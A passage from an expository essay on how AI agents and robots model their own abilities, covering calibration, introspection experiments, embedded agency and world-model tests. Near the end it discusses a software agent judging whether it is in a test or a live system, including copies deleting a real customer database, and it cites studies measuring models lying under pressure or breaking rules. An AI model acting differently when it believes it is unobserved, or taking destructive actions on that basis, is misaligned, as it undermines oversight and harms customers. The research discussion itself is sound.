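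Nobody can write a complete list of an agent's abilities, because whether it can fix a bug, for example, depends on the bug. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether agents can tell which tasks they can do alone and which need a tool such as a search engine. All the models tested did substantially worse at this on tasks that depended on their own abilities. An agent that misjudges its abilities may call a tool it doesn't need, or answer from memory when it should have looked up the answer.

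The agent therefore has to estimate its chance of success, and there are several ways to score such estimates. Suppose three agents each attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds at the same four:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the 4 successes | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Estimate for the 6 failures | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Average estimate minus success rate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
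| Calibration error | 0.50 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent is calibrated if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success, and likewise for every other probability. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean estimate and the success rate across groups of similar estimates, weighted by group size. For agent C this is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

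Agent B is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one task from another. If its task were to steady the ladder, where the threshold is 0.625, it would never try. Agent C ranks the tasks perfectly, but it would try all ten because even its lower estimate is above the threshold. Someone who knew C's record could correct its estimates to 100% and 0%, and C would then try only the right four. That kind of correction can't help agent A.

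### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but more capable models tended to make better estimates only within Anthropic's Claude family.

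In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model could solve half the tasks. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would have accepted only those and earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made a profit of about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious about accepting any contract, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. At the end, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

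Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates. A model that accepted a bad contract had usually decided sensibly based on an inflated estimate, as the robot does when it puts p at 0.9.

An agent's estimates do not always improve once it has started work and seen how hard the task is. Barkan and colleagues gave models about 500 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

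Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder tasks. They gave the estimating to a separate agent built on the same model, which inspected the work at several points:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
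| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but it fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop did little to predict the outcome. Confidence then jumped when the agent saw a finished solution that looked plausible. The two studies used different tasks and models, and in one the model judged its own work in progress, while in the other a separate copy did. Any of these differences could explain why the estimates moved in opposite directions.

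If the delivery robot were as overconfident as GPT-5.2 Codex, it would estimate the risk of reaching for the ladder as 0.8 × 0.27, or 22%, and go ahead, even though the true risk would be 52%.

The estimating agent became less confident when asked to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failed solutions, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. GPT's fell equally on good and bad ones, and rescaling its original estimates gave a much smaller calibration error (0.01 compared with 0.30). But those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so after rescaling most would be near 35%, and the robot would become agent B. A second opinion from a different model is also of limited use. On 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before work began about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those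 shared predictions were right.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: agents' stated confidence can help rank tasks, but it should not be read as a probability until someone recalibrates it. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

### Training an agent to expect its own failures

Designers can reward honest estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model attempt each task six times and state, at every step, how likely the attempt was to succeed. The main reward for the estimate was:

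reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 0.3, an agent that states 0.3 receives 0.79 on average, and one that states 0.8 receives 0.54. Stating the true chance gives the highest average, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

On simulated household tasks, this kind of training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. But estimates can look good simply because they fall as an attempt drags on. In Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained agent in two of three environments. When he looked at tasks and attempts separately, he found that the agent had mainly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much weaker at telling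 a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A robot in an emergency needs both abilities. The first would help it decide whether to reach for the ladder, and the second whether to pull back once its grip had started to slip.

### Self-descriptions that would fit any assistant

A self-model also has to predict the agent's own behaviour. For a language model, the easiest way to get such predictions seems to be to ask it what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' predictions on nine sets of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

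They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| It also sees its own record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| Another model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
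| It sees the same questions but predicts for "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict for themselves | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The models seemed to apply a rough theory of how AI assistants behave to themselves, with a bias in their own favour. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those of assistants in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at self-prediction than the smaller models.

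The way a language model learns to describe itself helps explain this. Its training text says a lot about AI systems, but most of it describes earlier ones and some of it is fiction. Developers then train the model to give certain answers about itself. It may therefore state correctly that it is a neural network without having examined anything, just as the delivery robot could repeat from its manual that its arm lifts five kilos. If the motor has worn, that figure is wrong, and the robot needs to measure how much its arm can lift.

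*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes a test in which models failed to account for their own abilities. Researchers asked them to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer, and none pointed out that a model able to supply the answer should also be able to pick it.

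### Access to internal states

A model's own workings would be a better source of knowledge about itself than text. *Looking Inward* (2024) defined a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model trained on the same data does not. The paper reported that each model trained to predict its own answers to short hypothetical questions did so better than another model trained on the first model's behaviour. The advantage did not extend to long outputs such as stories.

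Later tests of the same idea disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model did, even a stronger one. Some of that advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, although models that don't write out their reasoning also had an advantage.

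Even if the advantage is real, it might not involve introspection. A model asked how it would answer a question can in effect start answering it, much as Winfield's robot ran a copy of its own controller. This works for a one-word answer but less well for a fifty-step task, where each step depends on how a website or a colleague responds to the previous one.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested access more directly by changing the model's internal state. He recorded the numbers inside one of Anthropic's models as it processed a request about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its internal numbers on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

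At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check that the injections didn't just make the model answer yes more often. He stressed that the model usually failed and that the rest of its account of its experience may have been invented.

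Researchers repeated the experiment on models whose workings are open to anyone, with mixed results:

- In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection made "yes" more likely to every question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. That accounted for the whole effect.
- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. They could detect that something was wrong but not identify what had been injected.
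- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection and identification to largely separate processes inside the network.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show introspection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or tampered with, so a model that only registered something unusual would have scored as well as one that introspected. The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's internals alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models could not tell manipulated text from injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues conclude only that this test can't establish introspection, and they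 don't rule out that models can introspect. They could not run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its internals.

For an agent in a dilemma, this dispute matters less than whether the signal is accurate. The delivery robot can rely on its charge gauge if the gauge is accurate, even though the gauge doesn't represent anything about itself. A general alarm that something was wrong inside a language model would be similarly useful, because the agent could stop and call a person. But an alarm that misses four in five injections, even under conditions chosen to suit it, isn't yet accurate enough.

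### Why self-models go out of date

A language model learns about AI systems from training text that people wrote before the model existed. Developers can add a description of the new model, but they have to write it before they know exactly how training will turn out. The same problem returns with every retraining, which can change the model's abilities without updating what it has learned about them. A model that learned from experience that it fails at long calculations may keep avoiding them after an update has made it good at them, or it may keep offering to do something it has since learned to refuse.

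To improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar trained it on a record of that behaviour. The model learned to predict the behaviour it had been trained on, but got little better at predicting anything else. The training also changed how the model behaved, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before. Bongard's robot could revise its self-model without altering its legs, but in a language model the same weights store the self-description and produce the behaviour, so correcting one can disturb the other.

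Designers can avoid this by keeping the record outside the model. A separate program could log what the agent attempted and whether it succeeded, and supply the success rate for similar tasks when the agent has to choose. In the earlier comparison, a second model made better use of a record than the model the record described, which suggests that little is lost by having a separate program do this. But the log describes the version of the agent that produced it. After an update, the designers would have to run the agent through a set of test tasks again, as Bongard's robot repeated its test movements after losing part of a leg.

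## Modelling an agent that is part of the world it predicts

Designers can correct a wrong arm length or an inflated success rate in an agent's model of itself by collecting more data. Other problems would remain even with perfect records, because the agent is part of the world it predicts. A complete model of that world would have to contain the model itself. The agent's predictions can also change what it does, and the people around it predict its behaviour and adjust their own.

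### A model that would have to contain itself

Suppose the delivery robot has 64 gigabytes of memory, all in use. A complete record of the robot would include those 64 gigabytes, so it would fill the memory and leave no room for the corridor, the door or the cleaner. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues more generally that an agent can't model its surroundings in every detail without also modelling itself in every detail, and that such a self-model would be as big as the agent.

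Running the self-model takes too long for a similar reason. The consequence engine in Winfield's e-puck had to simulate 300 seconds of possible action every half-second. If the simulated robot had its own engine, that engine would also need 300 simulated seconds for each half-second of the simulation, or 600 for each second. At the e-puck simulator's speed of 600 times real time, one decision would take:

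| Engines nested inside the first | Simulated time per decision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One | About 180,000 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| Two | About 108 million seconds | About 50 hours |

If every simulated robot had an engine, the calculation would never end.

Winfield avoided the regress by keeping the engine out of the robot's main control loop. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes a simulator that contains an exact copy of the ordinary controller but no copy of the engine, so the nesting stops after one level.

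As a result, the simulated robot behaves as the real one would with its engine switched off. When the delivery robot simulates a slow push, the simulated controller may keep pushing until the ladder falls. The real robot would have run its engine again half a second later, predicted the fall and stopped, so the robot rules out a push that might have been safe. The simulation can also make a plan look better than it is. A detour might take one minute in simulation, while the real robot would stop on the way to help somebody else and reach the patient too late.

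The same omission helps explain why the e-puck wavered between two rescues. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) reports a similar result when NAO humanoids faced the dilemma. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. Winfield called the robot "pathologically indecisive". A self-model that included the engine could have predicted the switching, but running it would have taken the computing times given in the table.

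An agent can compute less by leaving later decisions open and trusting its future self to make them well. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route in advance but not every movement. The delivery robot could likewise plan to reach the door and decide there how hard to push. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, and explain that it is hard to justify in formal logic. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the results of its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that trusts without a reason may put a task off forever, because it can always do it later. The solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one.

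### Predictions that change the choice

Suppose a screen in the lobby shows which entrance the delivery robot expects to use, and people gather there to meet it. To avoid the crowd, its designers have programmed it to use whichever entrance it didn't predict. If it predicts the front, it goes to the back, and vice versa. Either prediction would be false, and no amount of data about the robot's past behaviour would change that. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

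A probability can solve the problem. Let the robot go to the front if the predicted probability of "front" is below 0.5, go to the back if it is above 0.5, and toss a coin if it is exactly 0.5:

| Predicted probability of "front" | What the robot does | Actual probability of "front" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Goes to the front | 1 |
| 0.5 | Tosses a coin | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Goes to the back | 0 |

The only correct prediction is 0.5, and it is correct only because the robot flips a coin when the prediction is 0.5. If the robot always went to the front in that case, every prediction would be wrong.

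Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If the robot followed whichever prediction the screen showed, either one would be correct, and anyone who controlled the screen would control the robot.

An agent that is certain of its own choice can also be unable to evaluate the alternatives. The robot might estimate how likely a push is to injure someone by dividing the probability that it pushes and injures someone by the probability that it pushes. If it is already certain that it will go round, both probabilities are 0, and 0/0 is undefined, so the robot has no estimate of the harm it is avoiding.

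Demski and Garrabrant show with the "five-and-ten problem" that an agent can even end up making the worse choice. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking $5 would earn more than taking $10. If the program finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0":

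1. If a proof of this statement existed, the program would find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement would then be true.
3. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent would not take the $10.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

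With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Further thought doesn't help, because the reasoning contains no mistake.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. For the delivery robot, this would mean sometimes pushing the door into the ladder. Random trials can also mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would reject anyone who stole as a matter of policy.

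Winfield's engine avoids these puzzles by imposing each action on the simulated robot and recording what follows. It treats the choice as an input from outside the world, so it does not have to predict whether the robot would choose that action. This works well as long as nothing else in the world depends on how the robot makes its choices.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The best-known theory of an ideal learning agent makes the same separation. Marcus Hutter introduced the agent, called AIXI, in 2000. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far. It weights each remaining program q by:

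weight(q) = 2^(−length of q in bits)

A program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

None of these programs can contain AIXI itself, because no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can change the way it chooses. A delivery robot built on this assumption could learn that falling downstairs leads to low reward. But it would still plan as if it could choose perfectly after the fall, even if the fall would crush its computer.

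The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, "joint AIXI", in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. They proved that an adversary can pick the agent's actions so that the agent never reliably learns this pattern, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such actions itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for any world without randomness.

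### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Two agents that try to predict each other have a further problem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If each player's program predicts the opponent by running the opponent's program, the two programs run each other forever.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) removed this loop by giving every program access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers only questions about whether a program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

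A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0 and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random. This is the same solution as the coin toss at the two entrances. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all such programs at once.

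With the oracle, both players in matching pennies choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who use the oracle to maximise their expected reward always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some oracle. The theory no longer has to treat the other player as a special case, so a single program can describe a corridor together with the robots and people in it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses a shared oracle to stop players from reasoning endlessly about each other's reasoning.

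An ordinary computer can't act as a reflective oracle, but it can approximate one. Wyeth and Hutter point out that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, though in general nobody can tell when this has happened. Researchers have not shown that AIXI can be approximated so easily. However, agents based on these oracles still need unlimited computation, and the theory assumes that they know every consequence of their beliefs. The guesses might also take far too long to settle to be of much use to a robot that has to decide within half a second.

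### Predicting oneself along with everything else

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into a theory of agents that predict both their next observation and their own next action. Each of the agent's hypotheses, called a "universe", describes the agent and its surroundings together. A language model trained to continue records of actions and observations also predicts both, and Meulemans and colleagues hope their theory will help explain agents built on such models.

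The agent's initial beliefs must give the true universe a nonzero probability, a condition called a grain of truth. If they do, the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities as it gathers experience, even if other agents are also learning and changing.

Because each universe includes the agent, its own choice can be evidence about what others will do. For example, two identical delivery robots are approaching each other in a busy corridor. Each can keep to its own side or cut across the middle. The table shows how many minutes the first robot saves:

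| | Second robot keeps to its side | Second robot cuts across |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps to its side | 3 | 0 |
| First robot cuts across | 5 | 1 |

Cutting across saves more time whatever the second robot does. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, therefore recommends cutting across. If both robots do so, each saves one minute, but each would have saved three if neither had. This is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself.

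Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in line with evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action reveals. If the second robot makes the same choice as the first with probability q, keeping to the side saves an average of 3q minutes, and cutting across saves q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q minutes. Keeping to the side is better if q is above 5/7, about 71%. A defender of causal decision theory would object that the first robot's choice has no effect on the second robot, so what the choice reveals about the second robot is no reason to make it.

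Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth settle close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. To provide the grain of truth, they give every computable universe some initial probability, with more for those that have shorter descriptions. This also favours universes with similar agents, since one description can cover several agents. Their ideal agents can predict each other consistently to any depth, but the construction uses reflective oracles, so it too requires unlimited computation and can only give engineers a standard to aim for.

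### People who predict the robot

People change their behaviour as they learn how a machine acts. Office workers who notice that the delivery robot always stops for them may begin to step in front of it without looking. A model trained on recordings from the robot's first month would then underestimate how often people do this, because the robot's own behaviour has since changed how they act around it.

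When others can predict an agent, it has to consider its policy as a whole. Suppose people ask the delivery robot whether its parcel contains medicine. If it says "no" whenever that is true and otherwise refuses to answer, every refusal reveals that there is medicine inside. To protect patients' privacy, it has to refuse every time, even when the true answer would do no harm.

Demski and Garrabrant give a version with numbers. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. Never showing is the better policy, although whenever she holds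 a low card she could save 25 cents by showing it. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whatever policy would have seemed best in advance. But this requires the agent to have foreseen every possible situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Winfield describes two ways for a robot to model other agents. It can assume they follow a simple rule, such as moving in a straight line unless something blocks them, or it can run its whole consequence engine from another agent's position, as if that agent were a copy of itself.

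Winfield's group tested the simple rule by having two robots, both with consequence engines, approach each other head-on. The corridor study had predicted that this kind of meeting would cause trouble. In four of five runs the robots passed without difficulty, usually because one turned first and the other could respond. In the remaining run, they turned into each other's path at the same moment and did a short "dance" before finding a way past. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the experiment shows that the problem occurs but doesn't establish how often.

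The first robot could have predicted the other's turn by running the other's full engine. But that engine contains a model of the first robot, so the regress returns. Even one extra level would take about five minutes at the speeds in the earlier table. Winfield also points out that a robot can't assume that people, or robots of a different design, work the way it does.

People manage with only a few levels of reasoning about each other's thoughts. *I in an other's eye* (Dix, 2017) cites research on how well children understand stories about characters' thoughts. By the age of ten, children were good at following what one character thought about another's thoughts. With one more level they did only slightly better than chance, and with two more they failed. A robot that modelled people two levels deep might therefore predict many of them well, though adults may reason further than children.

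A robot can also learn about others by watching them. In another of Winfield's examples, one robot saw a second robot take a detour to its goal. To work out why, it simulated the routes the second robot could have taken. If the direct path had been clear, the first robot inferred that the detour was intentional and copied it. If an obstacle had blocked the path, it inferred that the detour was unavoidable and went straight to the goal. The same method could help the delivery robot tell whether someone in the corridor was heading for the door or walking round a trolley.

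Asking is easier still. In some trials, the rescuing robot called out "danger!" to the robot that stood in for a human. If that robot replied "ok, understood", the rescuer changed its model of that robot from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it continue towards the danger. With real people, the rescuer would also have to judge whether they had understood the warning or were just being polite.

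### Modelling others before the self

Winfield's robots start with a model of themselves and may extend it to others. Dix argues that designers should instead start by building robots that understand people, and let a self-model develop from that.

A robot would begin with simple social actions, such as waving its arm to attract attention. Next it would learn to recognise people's goals and help with them. For example, if someone building with blocks was collecting red ones, the robot might push a red block towards them. It would need a drive to cooperate, but it would not have to represent its own goals. Finally, its models of people would include what they thought about the robot, which would give it a model of itself as seen by others.

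Dix thinks that modelling what other people think of a robot may be easier than building the robot's self-model directly. The robot's motives may be spread across a neural network in a form that it cannot read, and a direct self-model would have to translate them into explicit statements. A model of other people's views of the robot could consist of explicit statements from the start. Dix also draws on child development, since children don't seem to understand their own mental states before those of others. As he acknowledges, this doesn't prove his account. The two abilities could develop together for some other reason. Dix argues for the approach but reports no robot built with it.

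In a moral dilemma, a self-model of this kind could help the delivery robot predict whether the cleaner expects it to stop, or whether people would blame it for pushing. It would be a poor guide to the robot's strength, because if everyone in the building believed that the robot could catch a falling ladder, the robot might believe it too. The robot would still need tests of its arm. Dix accepts that such a self-image can be false, and imagines a frightened robot that acts aggressively to impress others and comes to believe in its own confidence.

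### Knowing whether the surroundings are real

An agent may know what its surroundings look like without knowing whether they are real. In Winfield's design, for example, the copied controller drives a simulated robot through possible futures, and nothing in its program distinguishes a simulated wall from a real one. This is harmless because its commands never reach the real robot's motors.

For a software agent that developers test on copies of real systems, it matters whether the current system is a copy. Suppose the agent's task seems to require deleting a customer database. The deletion would destroy people's records in a live system but harm nobody in a test. If the copy is exact, the agent's observations are equally likely in both cases, so looking more closely can't change its belief about which system it is in. It can learn this only from differences between the copy and the real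 system, such as customers with obviously invented names.

Demski and Garrabrant list a related open problem called anthropic reasoning, which is how an agent should reason when there may be several copies of it. For example, 100 copies of the software agent might see the same screen, 99 of them in tests and one in the live system. A copy that considers itself equally likely to be any of the 100 will put the chance that the database is real at 1%. If it acts on the most likely case, that it is in a test, it will delete the database. But all the copies run the same program on the same observations, so the one in the live system will also delete its database, and the customers are certain to lose their records. The agent can avoid this by multiplying the 1% by the size of the loss, or by choosing as if it were deciding for all 100 copies at once.

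## Testing whether the model is right

A delivery robot that has carried parcels for a year without hurting anyone may still have a bad model of the building. For example, its model could leave out ladders, and the robot could still have hurt no one if it never encountered a ladder behind a door.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example based on the game Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always treats all seven columns as open keeps no record of the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of possible positions. A tester who checked one move at a time would rate it almost perfect. The tester would have to follow the game long enough to fill a column to discover the flaw.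 The theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't apply to such a specialized program.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained only on driving directions would learn a street map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They then trained three transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on random walks.

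All three networks did well on ordinary tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then used a property of any world with a fixed set of states. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different intersections, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be several turns long. The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and scores how often the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes to different intersections and looks at the continuations that the network accepts after one route but not the other. Precision is the share of these that are truly legal after only that route, and recall is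 the share of all such legal continuations that the network finds.

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the intersections in their true positions and added false streets only where a route forced them to. Their map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

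Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and they made sure that the destination was still within reach. The table shows the share of routes that were valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
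| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route network's training routes had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one, so this network seems to have failed nearly every time it had to leave its planned route. A delivery robot with the same weakness would work well until an obstacle, such as a trolley parked in a corridor, forced it to take a different route.

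### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, the one behind the impossible street map. They averaged the network's internal numbers over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

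To check that the network used the patterns, the researchers edited its representation of the taxi's position. When the taxi was one turn from its goal, they subtracted the pattern for its intersection and added the pattern for another intersection next to the goal that required a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used patterns for random intersections. In a further test, they recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns.

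The network failed because it lost its place on the map. It stores over 4,500 overlapping patterns, and the signal for the current intersection can become too weak to stand out from the others. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at a different intersection. This happened mostly when a long ride was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so better tracking solved only part of the problem.

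This reply doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and both networks almost always failed the hard detour test. They probably need more varied training data, while the random-walk network needs to keep better track of its position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) had already found that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task. Beckmann and colleagues tested a deep but narrow network, which passed the hard detour test 77.5% of the time.

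The random-walk network has similar patterns for intersections that allow the same turns, so when it mistakes one intersection for another, the next turn is usually still legal. The same grouping would be dangerous in the delivery robot if it led the robot to mistake a sleeping child for a bag.

### Predicting orbits without the forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

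F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicted orbits had learned anything like this law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

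A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should need only a few examples to predict forces. The researchers tested this by training the network a little further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

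The researchers found a related pattern in Othello. They took networks trained to predict moves and retrained them to output the whole board. When the output board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict the next move but had lost some of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to the design of the network. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data to make the network more stable. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two:

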